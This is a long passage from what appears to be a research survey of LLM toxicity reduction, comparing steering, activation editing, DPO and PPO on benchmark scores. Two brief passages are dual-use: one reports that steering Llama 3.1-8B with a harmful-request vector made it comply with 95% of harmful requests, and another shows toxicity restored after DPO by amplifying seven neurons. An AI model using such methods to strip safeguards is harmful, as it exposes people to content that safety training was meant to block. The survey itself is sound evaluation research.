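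w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and b is a point on it. For each candidate token, the program computes the activations g that the model would have after adding that token. The margin w·(g − b)/‖w‖ is the distance to the boundary, positive on the clean side and negative on the toxic side. A softmax, the function that also turns a model's token scores into probabilities, converts the candidates' margins into shares that add up to 1. With s(a) as the share of token a, the rule is

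π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(α · s(a))

This is RAD's formula with a different score. SASA assumes that a single flat boundary separates toxic from clean text well enough.

### TIDE

TIDE leaves the token probabilities alone and changes the prompt instead. Each prompt token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let X be the embeddings of the whole prompt and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the text that the model writes from them. A step against the gradient of Φ would lower the score, but nobody outside Jigsaw can compute a gradient through the Perspective API. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore estimate it by trial and error:

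1. The model writes a continuation from X, and Perspective scores it.
2. The program makes N copies of X, adding random noise μU₁, …, μU_N to them. The model continues each copy, and Perspective scores the results.
3. The program combines the scores into an estimate of the gradient, g = (1/N) · Σ Uᵢ · [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)]/μ.
4. It moves X a fixed distance in the opposite direction, replacing X with X − η·g/‖g‖.
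5. It stops if the new continuation scores below 0.5, and otherwise starts again, up to ten times.

If one sample of noise raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.6, the step moves away from the first and towards the second, with twice as much weight on the second. Eight noisy copies per round were enough for three of the four models, but Llama needed 16.

A safeguard keeps the new embeddings at a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 to the originals, a loose limit that allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. Even so, when Saglam and Kalogerias converted the changed embeddings back into words, they recovered the original prompt every time. The changes are therefore too small to turn any token into another, but large enough to alter what the model writes. TIDE requires feeding embeddings into the model, so it cannot be used with services that accept only text.

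### The 2026 comparison

Saglam and Kalogerias ran the methods on the 1,199 challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1. They rescored all outputs with the current version of Perspective. These are their results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.591 | 4.13 | 0.639 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 | 0.562 |
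| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 | 0.250 |
| SASA, α = 100 | 0.579 | 4.20 | 0.621 |
| RAD, α = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 | 0.120 |
| RAD, α = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 | 0.046 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 | 0.003 |

The strongest RAD setting in the main comparison is α = 100. At α = 500, RAD reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.062 and a toxicity rate of 0.005, but its perplexity rose to 35.79. The fairest comparison is between TIDE and RAD at α = 50, because their perplexities almost match. TIDE scores lower on both toxicity measures in that comparison.

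Saglam and Kalogerias tested only RAD, SASA and TIDE on the newer models, since the other methods depend on components built for GPT-2. The next table shows RAD at the setting where its perplexity is closest to TIDE's.

| Model | Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Untreated | 0.572 | 3.54 | 0.617 |
| | RAD, α = 75 | 0.194 | 5.19 | 0.098 |
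| | TIDE | 0.184 | 5.21 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untreated | 0.341 | 4.28 | 0.295 |
| | RAD, α = 10 | 0.275 | 4.41 | 0.202 |
| | TIDE | 0.144 | 4.20 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Untreated | 0.547 | 3.36 | 0.588 |
| | RAD, α = 50 | 0.206 | 4.31 | 0.121 |
| | TIDE | 0.151 | 4.57 | 0.002 |

TIDE clearly outperforms RAD on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama the two methods are close, and RAD has lower average toxicity across all continuations, as opposed to the worst of three (0.150, compared with 0.164 for TIDE). This conflicts with Saglam and Kalogerias' statement that TIDE is consistently better at equal perplexity.

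The toxicity rates also favor TIDE, because it keeps searching until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the rates count texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. A rate near zero shows that the search usually succeeds, but it is weak evidence that a reader would find the text less toxic. RAD does not use Perspective, although its reward model was trained on comments that Jigsaw released.

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledged this advantage and rescored the same texts with Detoxify, an open classifier. TIDE still had lower expected maximum toxicity than RAD at similar perplexity on all four models, but its lead almost disappeared on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama (0.123 against 0.127). The lead remained on Gemma (0.112 against 0.145) and Qwen (0.091 against 0.237). TIDE's lead therefore does not come only from exploiting quirks of Perspective, though on GPT-2 most of it seems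 to depend on the choice of classifier. Detoxify is only a partly independent check because it is based on Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.

This comparison lacks a useful baseline, best-of-n sampling with Perspective scoring the candidates. TIDE used 3.17 rounds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and scored nine continuations in each round, or about 29 in all. Best-of-n could score the same number of ordinary continuations. At temperature 0.1 these would be much alike, so best-of-n would probably do worse, but at higher temperatures it could be a serious competitor.

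### Why SASA failed at low temperature

SASA had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large in this test, although Ko and colleagues had reported large reductions in toxicity. They drew 25 continuations per prompt with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens but otherwise keeps the draw random. At α = 500, SASA reduced the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts from 0.327 to 0.083, while perplexity rose from 6.62 to 12.12. For Llama 2-7B on the challenging prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.870 to 0.426 and the toxicity rate from 0.974 to 0.447. With RAD, expected maximum toxicity on these prompts was 0.481 at about the same perplexity. Adding a filter for 403 banned words to SASA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.20 to 19.66.

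Saglam and Kalogerias blame the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens, by raising the ratio of any two probabilities to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. Suppose a toxic token is twice as likely as a clean one, and steering multiplies the clean token's relative probability by 10. At temperature 1.0, the clean token becomes the favourite by 5 to 1. At temperature 0.1, the original ratio of 2 becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the same push leaves the toxic token ahead by about 100 to 1. (The example assumes that the program steers after applying the temperature.)

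This can't be the whole explanation, because RAD worked at the same temperature and in the same software. The size of the adjustment probably matters too. RAD multiplies α by rewards that can differ by as much as 1. SASA first converts its margins into shares that sum to 1, which leaves only small differences when there are many candidates. If one of 50 candidates has a margin 0.5 higher than all the others, its share is 0.033 against 0.020. At α = 100, that multiplies its relative probability by only 3.6. The weak result for DExperts may have a similar cause, since its α stayed at the default value.

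A repeat at temperature 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt, partly supports the explanation. SASA at α = 100 now lowered the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large from 0.912 to 0.448 and its toxicity rate from 0.991 to 0.443. On Qwen3-4B, it still lowered expected maximum toxicity only slightly, from 0.589 to 0.558. RAD did only moderately better, at 0.481. A stronger setting might have helped SASA, because Saglam and Kalogerias stopped at α = 100 in this repeat, whereas Ko and colleagues got their best results at 500.

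Chance affects every score at temperature 1.0, so Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted TIDE by averaging the scores of eight continuations wherever they had previously used one, for a total of 72 continuations per round. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.324 on GPT-2 and 0.233 on Qwen, and the toxicity rate was exactly zero on both. The stopping rule does not fully explain the zero rate, because an average below 0.5 still allows single continuations above 0.5, and one would expect a few with 25 draws for each of 1,199 prompts.

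### A replication of DExperts

Surana and colleagues tested DExperts again in 2026, using GPT-2 Small and the helper models that Liu and colleagues had released. They generated one continuation per prompt for a subset of RealToxicityPrompts and counted it as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5. The share of safe continuations rose from 95.8% without steering to 100% with DExperts.

The toxicity rates near 50% in earlier work are the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries, so they are not directly comparable with the 4.2% of unsafe texts. If each continuation had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, 25 tries would produce at least one toxic text for 66% of prompts.

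Surana and colleagues found the steered text repetitive, so they lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a penalty on repeated words. They list this penalty only for the steered runs, which makes it a second difference from the unsteered runs. The penalty probably had little effect on toxicity, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of DExperts. They report no perplexity, so the loss in fluency is unknown.

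Surana and colleagues then tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minorities without slurs, and 98.5% of the continuations were safe. They interpret the drop from 100% as a "robustness gap", and suggest that the anti-expert had learned from openly abusive comments and did not recognise subtler hate.

The experiment cannot show whether that is true, because it did not test unsteered GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. DExperts removed most of the toxicity if the untreated model would have produced 90% safe text, but did nothing if it would have produced 98.5%. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at 30 tokens instead of 20, so toxicity had more chance to appear. Perspective also detects implicit hate poorly, so some of the texts it counted as safe may have been hateful. The effect of DExperts on implicit hate therefore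 remains unmeasured, though the finding that it works on ordinary prompts is sound.

### Small models, short texts and the limits of perplexity

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The newer models in the 2026 comparison have between 2 and 8 billion. Only Deng and Raffel tested much larger models, using versions of LLaMA with up to 65 billion parameters, and RAD worked less well on LLaMA than on GPT-2. Nearly all the models tested are base models. Assistant models behave differently even before steering, so a reduction measured on a base model may not carry over to them.

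Twenty tokens amount to a sentence or less, so these tests would not detect a steering method that might distort a long answer more with each token. TIDE raises a particular doubt because its search stops once the first 20 tokens are acceptable, and its procedure does not constrain what the model writes after that.

Low perplexity is the usual evidence that steering has not damaged the text, but dull and repetitive writing also tends to score low. With the same grading model, untreated GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 4.13 on the challenging prompts at temperature 0.1 and 7.66 at temperature 1.0. Readers would not necessarily prefer the lower-temperature text, since models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. In one sample from Schick and colleagues, GPT-2 XL produced the same death threat three times in a row, both with and without self-debiasing. The second and third threats would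 have low perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict.

Evasive text can go unnoticed in the same way. Another of their prompts describes a film about a man who keeps a child chained up. The self-debiased continuation explains that he "has to deal with the consequences of his actions" and then starts to say nearly the same thing again. It is grammatical and got a toxicity score of 11%, but it tells the reader almost nothing about the film. Liu and colleagues and Deng and Raffel report counts of distinct word pairs, which detect some repetition but not vagueness. Saglam and Kalogerias rely on perplexity alone.

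Perplexity can also worsen without readers noticing any damage to the text. Schick and colleagues found that self-debiasing at α = 100 worsened the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 17.5 to 21.4. Yet their raters judged 87.0% of the self-debiased continuations fluent, against 83.3% of the untreated ones, and found them slightly more coherent.

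## Experiments on hidden activations: steering them, and what preference training changes

Activation steering changes the hidden activations that a model uses to compute token probabilities. Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after direct preference optimization (DPO) to find out how this training makes the model less toxic.

### Making and applying a steering vector

The model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, h, with 1,024 entries in GPT-2 Medium and 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B. Each layer adds its output to h, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the final version. As Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locus*, adding a vector from outside therefore has the same form as adding the output of one more component.

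The commonest way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of means. Researchers run toxic and harmless texts through the model, record h at a chosen layer and average each group. The steering vector v is the toxic average minus the harmless one. While the model writes, the program replaces h with

h − α·v

Suppose h had only two entries, one tracking toxicity and the other informality. If the toxic texts average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1), then v is (2, 1). Subtracting v lowers toxicity but also makes the text more formal, because the toxic examples happened to be more casual. Tallini and colleagues see this as the main weakness of the method, since v contains every difference between the two groups of examples.

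The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries of h and converts it into a probability that the text is toxic. The weights form a vector, which the program can subtract in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with about 500,000 labelled comments, and it correctly classified 94% of the comments held out from training. High accuracy does not prove that the model uses this vector when it generates text, so researchers have to subtract the vector and see whether the output changes.

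The effect of α is easiest to see in the last layer, where the model scores each token by taking the dot product of h and the token's vector e. If we ignore a final rescaling step, subtracting α·v multiplies the token's relative probability by exp(−α·(e·v)). Suppose e·v is 0.1 for a swearword and −0.05 for an irrelevant word. At α = 30, the swearword keeps 5% of its relative probability and the irrelevant word's is multiplied by 4.5. At α = 60, these figures are 0.25% and 20. Raising α further removes little additional toxicity and increasingly favours words that do not fit the context.

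Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off in Llama 3.1-8B. The untreated model had an average toxicity of 0.496 on the challenging prompts and a perplexity of about 7 on Wikipedia text. At α = 2, toxicity was 0.335 and perplexity 15. At α = 3, toxicity fell to 0.267, but perplexity rose to 34. These perplexities are converted from the logarithms they report. They used α = 30 for GPT-2 Medium, so a value of α means little outside the model and vector it was chosen for.

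### What DPO changed in GPT-2 Medium

Lee and colleagues studied what happens to a model's toxic tendencies during DPO. They examined the neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which has 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. A neuron's activation is a single number that depends on how well h matches the neuron's input vector. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the result to h. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. When active, these neurons made swearwords and insults more likely.

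They then trained the model with DPO on up to 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair without steering, and the toxic one while steered by PPLM, guided by the toxicity probe. No person chose between the continuations, so the experiment tests the DPO algorithm and not the effect of human judgments.

The table gives the average Perspective score on the 1,199 challenging prompts. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, not how fluent its own output is. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations.

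| GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| One toxic neuron's output vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic neurons made more sensitive | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |

Lee and colleagues chose the steering strength α so that steering and DPO would have similar perplexity. At that setting, DPO's outputs were somewhat less toxic than those from probe steering, but steering achieved most of the same reduction with a single subtraction.

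DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the output vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean the same direction). But the toxic neurons responded less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in h away from the values that activate them. Before training, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with an insult. Afterwards it wrote "work" and went on to praise the person.

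The last row of the table is a test of this explanation. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons that best matched the probe and multiplied their input vectors by ten, so that a weaker match would activate them. Toxicity returned to its original level, and perplexity did not rise. DPO had therefore bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without erasing it. (The close agreement between 0.458 and 0.453 may be partly luck, since Lee and colleagues give no result for the same change in the untreated model.)

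### Why toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang and colleagues tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons was enough to explain the drop in toxicity after DPO. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO and then used activation patching. In each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO and left the rest of the network unchanged. If those neurons accounted for DPO's effect, toxicity should fall about as much as it did after training.

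Patching the 256 neurons that best matched the toxicity probe reproduced only 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore works best for the model they studied, GPT-2 Medium, but accounts for only about a quarter of the effect there. Making seven neurons more sensitive restored toxicity in GPT-2, but whether it would do the same in Llama is an open question.

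The rest of the effect came from small changes across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the match between its output vector and the probe. After DPO, this contribution had fallen in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and risen in the others. The small surplus of reductions made the output less toxic. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons with a lower contribution into four groups:

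| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | falls |
| towards toxicity | negative | becomes more negative |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises |
| away from toxicity | negative | moves towards zero |

In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, 90% of them have negative activations, mainly because of the model's activation function.

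Patching all four groups together lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and reproduced 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. This is good causal evidence that the effect is widely distributed. It is weaker evidence that the four groups are separate mechanisms, because they are the four possible combinations of two signs, so every neuron with a lower contribution must fall into one of them. The patch also left out all the neurons whose contribution had risen, which helps explain why it lowered toxicity more than DPO in two of the models.

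The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions, for strong swearwords, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the output vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, so they could no longer be sorted into the groups.

Both teams suspect that DPO makes small, widely spread changes because its training penalizes departures from the original model. Neither team tested this by training without the penalty.

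### Does activation editing outperform DPO?

Yang and colleagues used their findings to develop a method called activation editing. It takes a chosen share of neurons, starting with those that best match the probe, and changes each one's activation by 1% in the direction shown in the table above. In Llama, a share of 55% is about 250,000 neurons. The method requires the probe but no DPO training or preference pairs. In one version, the researchers replace the probe with a toxic direction derived from the vectors of five swearwords and five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace".

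They conclude that editing outperforms DPO. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B, with toxicity scored by Detoxify:

| Llama 3.1-8B | Toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| Probe steering | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| Activation editing, 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| Activation editing, 80% of neurons | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

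DPO is clearly better than probe steering, with lower toxicity, a much higher F1 and about the same perplexity, but its comparison with editing is less clear. At equal toxicity, editing leaves perplexity almost unchanged at about 7, while DPO doubles it to about 15. But F1 falls by 13% with editing and by only 2% with DPO. F1 is lower after editing than after DPO on all four models, with the smallest gap on GPT-2 Medium (0.183 against 0.195). So the claim holds for toxicity and perplexity but not for F1, where Yang and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

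It is unclear whether F1 or perplexity matters more here. A sentence has many good continuations, so a lower F1 may only mean that the model chose different words. Stable perplexity on Wikipedia text does not guarantee that the model's own writing is good. The comparison did not include human readers, whose judgments could have resolved the question.

DPO training may also have gone badly on Llama, where perplexity doubled, compared with a rise of only about 7% in GPT-2 Medium. Yang and colleagues appear to have used the preference pairs from the earlier study, in which GPT-2 wrote both texts. If so, part of the increase may come from training a stronger model on a weaker model's prose. Their toxicity figure for Mistral after DPO also varies between tables, from 0.191 in one to 0.221 in another, but editing scored lower than both, at 0.125.

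### Steering fewer components, or only some tokens

Ordinary steering is equally strong at every token, including those in harmless text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the damage, using a vector that steers a model away from bananas. When given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the steered model started writing about computer code.

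Their remedy is a gate, a small classifier in each layer that estimates from h how likely it is that the text is of the unwanted kind. With g as this probability, the rule for a simple steering vector becomes

h ← h − g·α·v

If the steering strength α is 2, a token with a gate value g of 0.9 gets a push of 1.8 times the steering vector v, and a token with g = 0.02 gets 0.04 times v. Training the gates took only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. With gating, the model continued the fairy tale normally.

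Other recent methods steer fewer components. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steer only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They rank the heads by an estimate of how far each is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, then steer between 5 and 36 of the roughly 1,000 in a model of the size they used. To check the ranking, they switched off the top 36 heads in Llama 3-8B without any steering. Toxicity fell by 16%, and perplexity stayed close to its original level. When they instead switched off 36 heads chosen by how accurately a probe could detect toxicity in them, perplexity nearly doubled, which suggests that the heads where toxicity can be detected are not always the ones that produce it.

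Tallini and colleagues also select heads. They then collect words related to the property they want to change and keep only the part of the vector v that affects the model's scores for those words. They do this to remove accidental differences, such as the informality in the earlier example.

Two further designs borrow from control engineering. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapt the method behind many thermostats and cruise controls. Let r(k) be the difference between the harmless and toxic averages at layer k. Their steering vector for that layer is

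K₁·r(k) + K₂·[sum of r over the earlier layers] + K₃·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants. The middle term corrects differences that persist from layer to layer, and the last term limits overshooting.

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that these vectors are computed in advance, so the steering does not respond to the text the model is writing. Their method sets a target for each layer and applies a correction proportional to the gap between the target and the current h. It also accounts for how later layers will transform the correction, using a linear approximation calculated beforehand.

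The next table shows how each design changed toxicity, perplexity and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The studies used different prompts, classifiers and perplexity measurements, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Design | Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated steering (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5-7B | 29.4% → 9.8% | 10.7 → 11.0 | 74.2 → 73.0 |
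| Selected heads (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 13.0 → 13.0 | – |
| Selected heads and words (Tallini and colleagues) | Llama-8B, chat version | 0.132 → 0.020 | 9.4 → 14.3 | 68.1 → 68.2 |
| Feedback control (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama 3-8B | 5.8% → 0.7% | 5.7 → 6.1 | 65.3 → 64.5 |
| Optimal control (Skifstad and colleagues) | Llama 3-8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 66.0 → 67.1 |

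Some of these gains over plain steering are substantial. On Qwen 2.5-7B, the same vector without a gate lowered toxicity only to 14.2%, at about the same perplexity and MMLU score. Other gains are small or come with higher perplexity. Plain difference-of-means steering lowered the Llama chat model's toxicity to 0.028 at a perplexity of 11.2, and the further drop to 0.020 came with a much larger rise in perplexity. On Gemma 2-2B, feedback control reached 0.51% and the best earlier method 0.68%, but each figure varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

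Skifstad and colleagues tested the feedback controller independently. It lowered toxicity to 0.70% on Llama 3-8B, about as well as Nguyen and colleagues had found, but it did not help on Qwen 2.5-14B (3.5%, compared with 3.3% untreated). Their own method lowered toxicity to about 0.2% or less on all four models in their main comparison. It raised perplexity by 37% on Gemma 2-2B and 24% on Llama 3-8B, although they call the increase minimal. The increase was only 9% and 3% on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, so larger models may tolerate steering better.

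MMLU scores barely changed in any of these experiments, even where perplexity rose by half. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the test may miss damage that builds up over longer text. Wang and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems, which require several steps of written reasoning, and found larger losses. At the setting in the table, Llama 3-8B's accuracy dropped from 51.4% to 46.7%.

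### Low toxicity scores from broken text

Wang and colleagues' tests of stronger settings show that steering can easily lower the toxicity score by making the model produce gibberish. They had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of each text from 0 (incoherent) to 2 (fluent).

| Model | Heads steered | α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
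| Llama 3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

The second and fourth rows have the lowest toxicity in the study, but most of the text was unreadable. The change to unreadable text was abrupt, so a safe value of α is hard to guess without testing.

Such failures don't show up in every quality measure. When Yang and colleagues edited 80% of Llama's neurons with the version that needs no probe, log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 5.82 (a perplexity of about 340). But F1 was 0.200, no worse than for most of their other edits at milder settings.

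### How little these tests involve readers

Researchers have learned a good deal about where toxicity arises in a network by switching neurons and heads on and off, but they have much less evidence about how readers would judge the text. Wang and colleagues had two members of their team rate texts for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the untreated model, 0.203 for an earlier head-steering method and 0.184 for CausalDetox. CausalDetox's improvement is equivalent to three or four texts out of 60 compared with the untreated model, and about one compared with the earlier method. Because these differences are small and the raters disagreed about toxicity in 13% of cases, the check cannot establish which method readers would find less toxic.

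Steering can improve a toxicity score while making the output wrong for the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the untreated model writes that illegal immigrants come to steal jobs and commit crimes, while the steered model writes that they come to seek better opportunities. That is an improvement if the model is speaking for itself. If someone had asked for a translation or summary of a hostile post, the same change would misrepresent the post but still improve the score.

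Steering can also increase harmful compliance. Nguyen and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 3.1-8B with a vector that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model then complied with 95% of harmful requests, while its scores on general tests fell by at most three points.

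## Direct comparisons of steered and trained models

A few studies have tested steered and trained models on the same prompts and scored both with the same classifier, but their results conflict. In one, reinforcement learning easily beat DExperts. In another, RAD easily beat DPO, and in a third, DPO beat two inference-time methods. None of these studies includes a constitutional method, and none shows that its trained models learned from people's preferences between answers.

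### Reinforcement learning against steering

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained GPT-2 Small with PPO and called the result Reinforce-Detoxify. The reward came from a toxicity classifier they had trained on comments released by Jigsaw. During training, the model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except 4,000 held out for testing. They then generated 20 continuations per test prompt with each method and scored the continuations with Perspective.

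| GPT-2 Small | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity rate, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.234 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.426 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.287 | 0.139 |
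| PPO | 0.174 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.005 |

PPO reduced toxicity far more than steering did, but the steering results are suspiciously poor. DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts by only 4%, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a 40% reduction on GPT-2 Large. On toxic prompts, it slightly increased toxicity. Faal and colleagues list the training settings for DExperts but not the steering strength α, so a weak setting may explain the poor results.

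The perplexity comparison used openings from Wikipedia about particular groups of people and did not include PPLM or DExperts. For six of the seven groups, PPO's perplexity was within about 9% of the untreated model's. For the seventh, religious groups, it rose from 71 to 95. Without the KL penalty, the PPO model often repeated one fragment of a word until the text ended.

*Quark* (2022) introduced another reinforcement learning method for unlearning unwanted behaviour such as toxicity and repetition. Deng and Raffel compared RAD with Quark and PPO, using GPT-2 Large and the 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

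| GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| RAD, α = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |

RAD has the lowest toxicity of the three, and its perplexity lies between those of PPO and Quark. But Ko and colleagues, who reprint the PPO and Quark figures, warn that published scores may come from different versions of Perspective. The scores of unchanged DExperts texts fell by 0.113 from one version to another, more than twice the 0.048 gap between RAD and Quark, so a difference in versions could account for RAD's whole lead.

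Ko and colleagues also list the two trained models beside a perplexity of 6.62 for the untreated model from their own run, which makes it look as if training roughly doubled perplexity. The increase is much smaller when compared with Deng and Raffel's figure of 11.31 for the untreated model.

Ordinary RLHF gives a model one reward for a whole text, which provides little information about which part was at fault. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) instead uses separate rewards for parts of a text, and training this way beat GeDi and DExperts on both toxicity and perplexity. As in *Quark*, the toxicity rewards came from the Perspective API, not from people. Perspective also scored the results, so the trained models had been optimized for the measure used to evaluate them, while GeDi and DExperts had not.

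### RAD against DPO

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained four small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, then applied either DPO or RAD to each. For DPO they used the preference pairs and settings from Lee and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Medium, and for RAD they used the recommended settings. The table gives expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations, scored by Detoxify.

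| Model | Prompts | Untreated | DPO | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | toxic | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.202 |
| | non-toxic | 0.350 | 0.179 | 0.034 |
| Pythia-410M | toxic | 0.782 | 0.612 | 0.239 |
| | non-toxic | 0.360 | 0.215 | 0.042 |
| Pythia-1B | toxic | 0.811 | 0.660 | 0.275 |
| | non-toxic | 0.360 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | toxic | 0.796 | 0.690 | 0.267 |
| | non-toxic | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.056 |

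Across all prompts, DPO reduced expected maximum toxicity by a factor of at most 1.6, in the smallest model, and by a factor of only 1.2 in Llama. RAD reduced it by a factor of 3.6 to 4.7.

RAD reduced toxicity by a factor of 3 to 4 on toxic prompts, compared with 7 to 10 on non-toxic ones. Coalson and colleagues suspect that a harmful context distorts its reward model's scores. This is plausible because RAD scores the whole text, including the prompt. After an insulting opening, every candidate token may get a low reward, leaving little difference to guide the choice between them. But DPO also did worse on toxic prompts, so RAD kept a large lead on both kinds.

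The choice of classifier explains part of that lead. Coalson and colleagues rescored the Pythia-1B texts with a classifier trained to detect implicit hate. DPO's reduction changed little, from 25% to 27%, while RAD's fell from 72% to 48%. RAD's reward model and Detoxify were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so Detoxify probably overstates RAD's reduction.

The study does not establish how much either method reduces fluency. DPO raised perplexity on web text by between 1% and 2.5%. RAD has no comparable figure because it rules out every token outside its list of candidates, which can make the perplexity of ordinary text infinite. Both methods slightly improved the models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage, but that test does not involve writing whole sentences.

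### Training against steering on Mistral-7B

Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, tested a larger model on harder material. They used Mistral-7B to generate continuations of up to 128 tokens for statements that express prejudice against minorities. The HateBERT classifier labelled each continuation as toxic or not. A second model scored how similar in meaning each continuation was to its prompt, to identify methods that avoid toxicity by producing irrelevant text.

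| Mistral-7B | Toxic continuations | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 33.1% | 0.48 |
| Model Arithmetic (combines attributes during generation) | 12.2% | 0.24 |
| CHRT (transforms activations) | 13.6% | 0.22 |
| PPO | 13.9% | 0.35 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 0.46 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 0.40 |

Klein and Nabi's contrastive perplexity method trains the model to assign low probability to toxic paraphrases of a sentence and high probability to harmless ones. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

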